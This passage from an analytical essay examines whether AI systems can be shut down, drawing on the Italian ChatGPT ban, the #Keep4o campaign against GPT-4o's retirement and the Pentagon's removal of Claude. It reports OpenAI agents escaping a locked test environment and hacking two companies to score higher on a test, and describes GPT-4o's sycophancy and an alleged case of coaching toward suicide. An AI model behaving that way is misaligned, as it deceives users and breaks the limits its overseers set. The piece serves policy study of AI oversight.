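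People could evade the ban because ChatGPT kept running outside Italy. A virtual private network would not help if a suspension made the developer turn off its own servers. The study also covers an early stage of dependence, since ChatGPT had been available for only about four months when the ban began.

### Opponents can organise too

Jedlička objected that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who push back, and many people in the United States are now pushing back. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data center construction, by CNBC's count. Nearly all the results went against the industry. According to the news site Capital B, its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents blamed data centers for higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

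Other opponents target the companies directly. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* listed a protest at Anthropic and an attempt to stop AI companies through the courts.

The ballot results are impressive, but Olson's theory could have predicted them. A data center's neighbours bear its noise, pollution and demand for water, while its benefits spread across everyone who uses the services it runs. The neighbours are a small group with a lot at stake, and they live close enough together to organise. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about nuclear power, which provoked a powerful backlash in many countries because people felt the effects of accidents locally. With a dangerous AI system, the position is often reversed, because the losses from a shutdown fall on a small group.

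Polls suggest that unease about AI extends well beyond the neighbours of data centers. *The pause before the gale* (2026), an economics newsletter, cites surveys in which six in ten Americans said AI was moving too fast. An official who suspended a system could expect some sympathy from them, but disliking the pace of AI is very different from wanting to turn it off. AI is common at work, so many people probably both use it and worry about it. Pollsters could better predict how they would react to a suspension by asking whether they would give up a particular service for six months to avoid a particular danger.

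### Divisions inside the AI companies

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the company's employees sided with him. In July 2026, employees across the industry called for slowing AI, which might have seemed to go against their own interests. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026), and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later.

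The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This makes the letter weaker evidence of division between staff and management. Employees who sign something alongside their chief executive risk little, and they might behave differently if management were fighting a shutdown order.

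On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, by Altman's account, one of those break-ins forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Altman later said that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". The pause counts against the claim that developers always find an excuse to carry on, though pausing training doesn't take anything away from existing customers.

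The *prisoner's dilemma* in the Axios headline is a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two AI companies each get 8 points if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each company will race, because 10 beats 8 and 5 beats 2, so both get 5 when they could have had 8. A rule that binds both companies solves the problem.

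Developers and their customers would prefer different kinds of shutdown. A developer that is suspended alone may lose its customers for good, but if the government stops every developer at once, no competitor can take them. The customers would much prefer that only one system stopped. An official might therefore anger developers with a narrow order or hospitals with a broad one, although developers would still lose revenue in a general halt.

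Calls to slow down grew more specific over the autumn. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, took this as a sign that industry leaders were starting to agree. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call. In November, Amodei published a plan for legislation. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes five parts, including outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

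David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to benefit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford outside testing more easily than a start-up can, and a limit on training new models would protect the companies that already have the best ones. But a company that sincerely feared its next model would probably ask for similar rules, so we can't infer the companies' motives from the plan alone. More importantly for shutdown, none of the measures the companies support would by itself turn off a model that customers already use.

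Defenders can be overruled only if a government wants to overrule them, and Sacks's reaction also shows that this can't be assumed. He was an adviser to the president, and he attacked restrictions that the industry's own leaders had requested.

The companies are also divided on open models, which anyone can download and run. Shortly before *Pacing the Frontier*, several of them backed a letter in favour of open models, which Willison points out Anthropic did not sign. Open models would give customers more substitutes if a government suspended one developer's system, but the government could not recall downloaded copies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing open models but concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

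### One supplier or all of them

The main objection to this view is that most of its evidence comes from cases where people lost one supplier and could use another. Cruise's passengers had taxis, and Italian programmers still had Copilot. The Italian studies don't measure how much the programmers would have lost if a general halt had removed every AI tool at once. Even then, programmers in 2023 could have gone back to writing code as they had a few months earlier, while someone who had never worked without AI would have no familiar way of working to return to.

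A general halt would also cost more than the pause in development that Barnett recommends in *The Closing Window*. But Barnett suggests that if governments couldn't trust their methods of monitoring AI chips, they might, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states check that they are off. This would also end the economic benefits of existing models, and Barnett expects it to make restraint significantly more costly.

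Narayanan and Kapoor might themselves oppose a general halt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis. They recall that scholars as well as companies opposed California's AI safety bill, and that many of the scholars objected because they thought the government was exceeding its authority. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue against extraordinary measures such as restrictions on what companies can release, and propose making society more resilient instead. An official who wanted to stop every AI system would have to overrule people like them, who have no product to sell and would not be satisfied with a substitute.

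The votes on data centers are also a poor guide to how people would react to losing AI. A town that rejects a data center may give up jobs and tax revenue it hoped for, but its residents can still use chatbots, which run on computers elsewhere. A shutdown would take away those chatbots and any AI systems their employers and hospitals had come to rely on.

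## Users who fought the retirement of GPT-4o

The retirement of GPT-4o better shows how people react to losing an AI system, because some of its users were sure nothing could replace it. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and it was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Many users liked its warmth. It was also prone to *sycophancy*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them even when they were wrong.

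GPT-4o's warmth and flattery probably both came from how it was trained. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the ones they preferred. A model trained this way will tend to please people, who may then want to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, cites a researcher who considers this a safety problem in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can happen without the model planning it, much as Civil War pensions gave veterans a reason to organise.

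### The removal in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. OpenAI gave no notice period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Only developers kept access, through the API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models.

Complaints filled Reddit within hours of GPT-4o's retirement. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* distinguishes users who had lost a working routine from those who felt the loss personally. One post with 10,000 upvotes described how GPT-4o had helped its author through anxiety and depression. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that other users announced they had cancelled their subscriptions.

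OpenAI gave in the next day. Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch how many people used it before deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August, all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. He also admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on for their work.

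Free users did not get GPT-4o back and had to use GPT-5. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch paying users to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if they had chosen GPT-4o. In an October livestream, Altman said GPT-4o was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults, at least for now.

### The retirement in February 2026

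On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by saying that the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities, more support for creative work, and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

OpenAI did not say how many people that was. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) applied the percentage to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. Sherwood News' *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* used ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users instead, which would give 800,000 people. The lower figure is probably closer because OpenAI was describing daily use, though more people would have used the model at least once a week.

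The #Keep4o campaign to save the model objected to the 0.1% figure. Its *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026) argues that OpenAI had counted hundreds of millions of free users who could not choose GPT-4o. This is a fair complaint. If one in twenty ChatGPT users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users, but the other 98% would still be choosing something else on a typical day.

A petition to keep the model had 21,900 signatures a few days after the retirement, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o* (2026). *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site ITHome, reports that just over 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February, with hundreds of paper cranes. By October the petition had 23,930 signatures, but OpenAI had not reversed its decision or replied to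 the campaign.

OpenAI's January announcement made no change to the API, although the company had already told developers in November that one version, tuned for chat, would leave it in February. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* put that notice at roughly three months. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave business and education customers some extra time as well. The other API versions lasted longer, so different groups lost GPT-4o on very different dates:

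| Who used GPT-4o | When access ended |
|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT users | 7 August 2025 |
| Paying ChatGPT users | 13 February 2026 |
| Developers using the version tuned for chat | 17 February 2026 |
| Business and education customers who had built it into custom versions of ChatGPT | 3 April 2026 |
| Developers using the original version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| Developers using the versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 (planned) |

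OpenAI announced the last of these dates on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. It says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. It has not explained why it gave less this time.

Whether or not OpenAI intended it, this schedule deprived the protesters of potential allies. A software company with a product built on GPT-4o had a large switching cost, but it could carry on as before in February, so it had no reason to join the campaign. The API also gave determined users a way around the retirement, and Quiroz-Gutierrez describes some who were using it to set up their own version of GPT-4o.

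### Who protested and what they wanted

Two studies have analysed the #Keep4o posts on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and sorted them all by theme. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the study's categories.

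The attached users could hardly switch to a rival product. One, who had named the AI companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." These users therefore stood to lose nearly the full value of the service, whereas a bank that needs its payments checked can switch to another provider and lose much less.

Lai also used keyword lists to test whether people who felt they had lost a choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9% of those that did not. Among posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced", the share was 51.6%, but that was only 16 of 31 posts. Language about grief and friendship showed no such pattern.

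The campaign's press release claims that these results prove the uprising was mathematically predictable, and that users whose choice was violated were twice as likely to join it. The study can't show this because every post in it carried the campaign's hashtag, so it included nobody who had decided not to join. Lai describes the results as associations, and people who wrote about being forced could be expected to write about their rights too.

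Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, covering August 2025 to March 2026. A language model did the sorting. (It was GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the users were trying to save.) Of the posts that were clear enough to classify, 48% made at least one specific demand, and many made several:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
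| That OpenAI explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to changes in the model's behaviour, including switching users to other models | 21% |
| More control for users over which model they use | 20% |
| An end to portraying users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Rights and welfare, whether of users, other people or AI | 12% |
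| A fairer transition, with more notice or better replacements | 12% |
| Long-term preservation of the model, or a copy to run independently | 4% |
| Compensation or another specific remedy | 1% |

The bottom row suggests that it would be hard to buy off a system's defenders. These users wanted the model, or at least an explanation, and hardly any asked for money. Some even offered to pay more. A case file that the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent to OpenAI proposed an extra subscription fee for access to an unchanging GPT-4o, with a daily limit on use to control costs. Such a fee could have covered the cost of running the model, but probably not of defending it in court.

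The percentages are provisional. Wu has checked the sorting of people's reasons on a sample of 200 posts but has not finished checking the sorting of their demands. The case file also reports an earlier analysis of what appears to be the same set of posts. In that analysis, 18% of those giving a reason said no replacement was good enough, compared with 28% in Wu's later version, so the results depend a lot on how the sorting is done.

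The campaign also ran its own survey of 645 people, which it prepared for the justice departments of California and Delaware. Of the respondents with a disability or health condition who had tried an alternative, 95% said that other models could not replace GPT-4o, and every respondent who had tried GPT-5.2 said it failed to meet their accessibility needs. The survey is good evidence that some disabled people relied heavily on GPT-4o, but the unanimous result for GPT-5.2 suggests that it missed people who had switched and were satisfied. Those people had little reason to answer a survey by a campaign to bring GPT-4o back.

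The #Keep4o users petitioned and appealed to regulators, so they were clearly a constituency. Olson's theory would not have predicted this from their financial stakes, but he allowed for exceptions such as personal ties. A small core did most of the campaigning. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study posted about ten times each, and even if all of them belonged to daily users of GPT-4o, they made up only about 6% of the 100,000 people who used it daily.

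### Why the second protest failed

The protest that failed, in February 2026, was apparently larger than the one in August 2025. In Wu's data, use of the hashtag peaked around the February retirement. The hashtag was new in August, and many people complained on Reddit without using it, so the real difference may be smaller. Still, it is hard to argue that OpenAI went ahead with the retirement because fewer people were protesting.

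The number of people affected had shrunk. In August, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and GPT-4o had been the default for most of them until OpenAI removed it. By January, OpenAI had moved all the free users and some of the paying users' conversations to other models. It could then cite the low use of GPT-4o as a reason to retire it. Because its own decisions had reduced the number of GPT-4o users, the company didn't have to persuade a large group to accept the loss.

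This also limited what the remaining users could threaten. The campaign announced a mass cancellation of subscriptions for 13 February. If all 100,000 daily users had cancelled a $20 subscription, OpenAI would have lost $2 million a month, and with 800,000 users it would have lost $16 million. There is no reliable count of how many cancelled. In August, OpenAI could not have known how many subscribers were angry enough to leave, and it could avoid that risk at little cost by restoring the old model to the menu.

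Better successors probably reduced the number of defenders further. GPT-5 was a day old when OpenAI restored GPT-4o. By January, users had been able to try GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 for months, and OpenAI had adjusted those models in response to their complaints. People who mainly wanted a friendlier tone could now get one. Those still using GPT-4o were the least likely to accept any replacement, which would help explain why the campaign became louder as the user base shrank.

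Lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to retire GPT-4o. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge consolidated 13 cases involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed somebody. In one of the lawsuits, a mother alleges that GPT-4o coached her son towards suicide. According to people briefed on the decision, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring the model partly because they had struggled to contain its potential for harm, a reason the public announcement did not mention.

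Some users believed that retiring GPT-4o was more dangerous than keeping it available. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and called getting rid of it "evil". An official deciding whether to suspend such a model would need to count both the people it might harm and the people who might be worse off without it. The lawsuits and testimonies don't show how many people are in either group.

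We can't tell from one case which of these changes mattered most, because they all happened between August and February. The loss of users seems to best explain why OpenAI could ignore the protest. The lawsuits do more to explain the timing, but OpenAI may have retired GPT-4o even without them. It retired GPT-4.1 and several other models on the same day, and it had already tried to remove GPT-4o in August, before most of the lawsuits were filed.

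OpenAI was also better prepared the second time. Staff had worked on how to announce the retirement respectfully, and the company could name a replacement and a date. Its August decision had come as a surprise, as had its board's firing of Altman in 2023, and OpenAI reversed that decision even faster than the firing was reversed. An official who urgently needed to suspend a system might be unable to give any notice and would have to rely on explaining the danger. Platformer's column urged AI companies to give users several months' warning, except when a model posed a risk of catastrophic harm.

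The August protest still kept GPT-4o available to paying users for another six months, during which OpenAI's chief executive said that it was harming some of them. OpenAI had not presented the original removal as a safety measure, so the users did not overturn a safety decision. But if the lawsuits' claims about the model are true, some people may have been harmed in those six months because others had demanded it back.

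A government suspension would also put the developer and its users on the same side, whereas OpenAI wanted GPT-4o gone and had no reason to help its defenders. The campaign even alleges that the company instructed GPT-4o to describe the change to users as positive. A developer fighting a suspension would want its product back as much as its users did, and could organise them through its accounts and message channels. The failure of the February protest is therefore weak evidence of how attached users would fare with a developer on their side.

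### Objections on behalf of the AI system

Most of the #Keep4o users were protesting their own loss. Wu found that 12% of the protesters' demands concerned rights and welfare, but these include the rights of users and other people, so 12% is only a rough upper limit on the share of demands made for the AI system's own sake.

Some people were mourning AI models before OpenAI launched GPT-5. On 2 August 2025, about 200 people gathered in a San Francisco warehouse for a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had recently turned off. According to Platformer, the funeral ended with a ritual meant to resurrect the model. It is hard to know how seriously the guests took this, and they had come to say goodbye, not to stop Anthropic.

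Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, warned later that month that such feelings could become a political movement. He expected many people to believe so strongly in AI consciousness that they would campaign for AI rights and even AI citizenship, and he urged companies not to build systems that seem conscious. The #Keep4o campaign resented the warning and blames it for news coverage that treated grieving users as mentally ill.

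In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and several colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, or have morally important goals of their own, in the near future. They do not claim that any existing system is conscious. They want companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their models for signs of consciousness or such goals, and prepare policies without waiting for certainty.

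This argument does not lead directly to opposing shutdown. A small chance that a model has interests is a reason to treat it with some care, but a weak reason to keep running a model that is likely to kill people. Turning off a model also doesn't destroy it if the developer keeps the weights. The developer can run the same model again years later, so a shutdown is more like a long pause than a death.

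Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models before it retires them. According to the #Keep4o Community's case file, Anthropic also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers and delayed the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because users wanted to keep it. The campaign was using Anthropic's record to embarrass OpenAI, so it had a motive to present that record favourably. But if its account of Sonnet 4.5 is accurate, users of at least one model besides GPT-4o have also delayed a retirement.

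In 2026, Anthropic banned cruelty toward its models. The ban covers how people treat a model while it is running and does not require anyone to keep it running. Campaigners could still cite it as a sign that even Anthropic thinks its models might have interests.

The public appears more sympathetic to AI systems than Suleyman would like, but sympathy may not turn into opposition to shutdown. In 2023, the Sentience Institute, an American research group, found that about one in five US adults thought some existing AI systems were already sentient, or able to have feelings. It also found that 71% agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect and 38% supported legal rights for it. Yet 69% supported banning sentient AI altogether, so many people must have supported both respect and a ban. ChatGPT was less than a year old then, and opinion may have changed considerably since people began to form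 relationships with chatbots.

The demands of the #Keep4o campaigners have become more modest. ITHome reports that in July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights under an open licence, or at least to promise not to delete them. Keeping the weights would cost OpenAI very little, and the company could still leave the model off. If OpenAI released the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could run GPT-4o, and neither OpenAI nor a government could reliably turn it off again.

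## The Pentagon's withdrawal from Claude

OpenAI didn't need the help of the users who campaigned for GPT-4o to turn the model off. In 2026, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, decided to stop using Claude. The staff who relied on Claude also had to remove it, so they could resist the decision just by working slowly.

### The dispute and the order

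The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said existing rules already prohibited both uses, and that it needed complete freedom in wartime. Anthropic said it could not in good conscience agree.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the military six months to move its work to another provider, as Judson, Wingrove and Eastland reported in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products*. Hegseth also called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that shuts a company out of defence work and that the government had previously used only for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

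News reports differ on whether the formal designation came on 3 or 5 March. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth issued the determination on 3 March, while Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced on 5 March that it had informed Anthropic. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

### How much work relied on Claude

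In late 2024, Claude became the first large language model to pass the Pentagon's checks for classified networks. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, it was the only one publicly known to run on those networks until early 2026. Palantir, a defence software company, used Claude in the Maven Smart System, the military's main platform for sorting intelligence and finding targets.

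The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the military used Claude in the war. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was to sift intelligence reports and summarise them faster than a human analyst could (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day, with a human still involved in the decisions.

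Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says its leaders had not realised how much they relied on one company. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the raid had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the software refused to work during the next operation. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael warned Hegseth, and that the leadership saw the Pentagon was "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

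Hendrycks and colleagues expect dependence to keep AI systems running. At the Pentagon, dependence also gave the leadership a reason to stop using Claude, because they feared that a supplier they didn't control might fail them. But this fear would do little to help a regulator stop a system that its users trust.

Removing Claude looked slow and expensive. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, but the Pentagon also had to rebuild the software around it, and staff had to learn which mistakes the new model was prone to. The replacement also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times. That was two to three times as long as Hegseth had allowed.

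### Foot-dragging as a form of defence

Reuters also found staff resisting the order. A Pentagon technologist said some were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to slow the phase-out too, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors were considering whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

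Some staff had already lost access to Claude. One official said they were now using Microsoft Excel to do some of Claude's former work by hand, such as searching large datasets. The official thought the change was wasteful, but said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

Foot-dragging avoids the difficulty Olson saw in organising large groups, because an analyst who delays replacing Claude can keep using it whether or not anyone else joins in. She also doesn't have to defend the delay publicly, since she can blame the paperwork.

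This also makes it hard for her superiors to tell resistance from ordinary slowness. The Air Force's removal order was less than a page long, but it was not issued until 21 May, seven weeks after the Pentagon memo it was carrying out. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found no explanation for the delay. The delay may have had nothing to do with anyone liking Claude, but it still gave Claude's users seven more weeks.

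The Reuters interviews don't show how common deliberate delay was, and many defence contractors moved quickly to replace Claude. Capital Brief reported within days that defence technology companies were replacing it, and that firms with large defence contracts were interpreting the rules very strictly. A contractor that kept Claude could lose its Pentagon work, which for many would be a far bigger loss than the cost of switching.

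Some contractors couldn't easily tell whether they had complied. Software companies build on each other's products, so a program might rely on Claude without its users knowing. Breaking Defense noted that even compiling an accurate inventory could be complex. Surveys of AI use are likely to miss this kind of hidden dependence, which could delay people who intended to comply.

### Exemptions and moving deadlines

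On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Davies would consider exemptions only for critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for limiting the risk, and only Davies could approve it.

Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*, expected "a flurry of waiver requests". The memo doesn't record how many units applied or succeeded. Its test was sensible, because a unit could not keep Claude merely by showing that it was the better product. The test also became harder to pass as the Pentagon approved other models, so exemptions justified in March might not have been by September.

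The deadline moved twice:

| Order | Date by which Claude had to be gone |
|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 29 September |

A lawsuit fits the timing of the final date better than staff resistance does. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the ban but delayed her order for a week so that the government could appeal (Gold and Cole, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's effort to ‘punish’ Anthropic*). That week ended on 2 April, the date on Davies's second memo. The new memo was almost identical to the first but no longer described Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Pentagon probably rewrote its instructions so that they would remain in force despite the court order, and doing so restarted the 180 days.

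The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove Claude by 1 September, four weeks before the final deadline, to leave time for administrative work.

### Lobbying against the label

Other technology companies defended Anthropic almost immediately. On 4 March, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, sent Hegseth a letter of concern. Some of Anthropic's investors contacted people they knew in the administration, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Four more trade associations wrote to the White House, and one of them, CCIA (2026), complained that the government was using procurement law to punish a company.

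This support continued in court. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists fifteen outside briefs in support of Anthropic and one in support of the government. Anthropic's supporters included trade associations, retired military officers, former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

Most of the lobbying concerned the supply-chain label, which could hurt Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon as a customer. Its defence contract was worth at most $200 million in total, about 1% of the $19 billion the company was then on course to earn in a year. But sales to businesses made up about 80% of its revenue, and the label might drive away any business that worked with the military or wanted to stay out of the dispute. The investors were trying to prevent a ban on Claude across all Pentagon contractors.

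A company can take a rival's business and still defend that rival, as OpenAI did. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on the Pentagon's classified networks. A few days later, Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy at OpenAI, said the company was trying to get the label removed from Anthropic. OpenAI benefited from the withdrawal, but the government could use the precedent against any American AI company. LaRossa said OpenAI had the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it had particular reason to worry.

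Anthropic therefore had many powerful allies, but few of them were asking the Pentagon to keep using Claude. A regulator who suspended a dangerous system could face a similar coalition. The developer's competitors might accept the loss of that one product but still fight the legal power used to suspend it.

### Two rulings that left Claude out

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic and set aside one of the two designations. She found that officials had wanted to punish the company for criticising them and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its own model. But she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

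The Pentagon had used that freedom throughout the case. Lin's order had blocked the ban since the spring, but in late July a government lawyer said the department was still winding down its use of Claude and planned to finish by 30 September (The Business Times, *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*).

The agency that had counted on a settlement may have done better. Reuters did not name it, but if it was a civilian agency, the court order gave it what it had been waiting for within weeks, even without a settlement. Delaying compliance with an instruction can work when there is a real chance that someone else will cancel it.

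On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate how a product works, whereas the law in the California case requires an adversary. The majority noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might fail when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request.

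Anthropic's court victory in August could not bring back a customer that had decided to leave. A victory that lifted a suspension would matter much more to a developer, because the developer could go straight back to serving customers who wanted its product.

### When Claude stopped running

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven had moved "months ago", that its users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, and that xAI's Grok was faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best of the models and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. The rivals may have improved since then, but Michael also had an obvious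 interest in calling the change a success.

After the appeals court's ruling, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The announcement came eight months after the designation, and after both Hegseth's original deadline and the final one.

The BBC's sources described a later and more difficult removal than Michael had. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the BBC's report, says the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering in the week before the announcement. The sources said Claude was part of Maven, where it helped identify possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude had been hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated into Maven.

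If Claude was still part of Maven a week before the announcement, Michael's statement was wrong. Both accounts could be accurate if Maven's main work had already moved off Claude and the late use was elsewhere, or if a few Maven functions still used Claude. Michael was speaking publicly about a programme he wanted to succeed, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so neither account is conclusive. In both accounts, the removal was unfinished when Michael spoke on 10 September.

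Even the announcement that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude may have been too broad. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities," and said it was not being used for the supply chain or the uses that Anthropic refused, which leaves open the possibility of other uses.

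One possible exception is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is particularly good at finding and fixing weaknesses in software. In May, Michael called it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. If so, the department was slowest to give up the product that was hardest to replace, as we would expect if depending on a system makes people resist losing it.

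The administration was also divided over Anthropic. Claude's defenders had a sympathetic cabinet member in Howard Lutnick, but he was the commerce secretary and they needed to persuade the Pentagon. On 2 September, Lutnick said of the company, "We trust Anthropic." *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Michael insisted the next day that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said in October that the company's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

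### If the order had been about a malfunction

Resistance inside the Pentagon probably caused some delay, but it did not stop the withdrawal. Eight months after the designation, the department announced that it had finished. That was less than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had suggested for a single recertification. His estimate may have applied only to the most difficult systems, or the Pentagon may have hurried its approvals.

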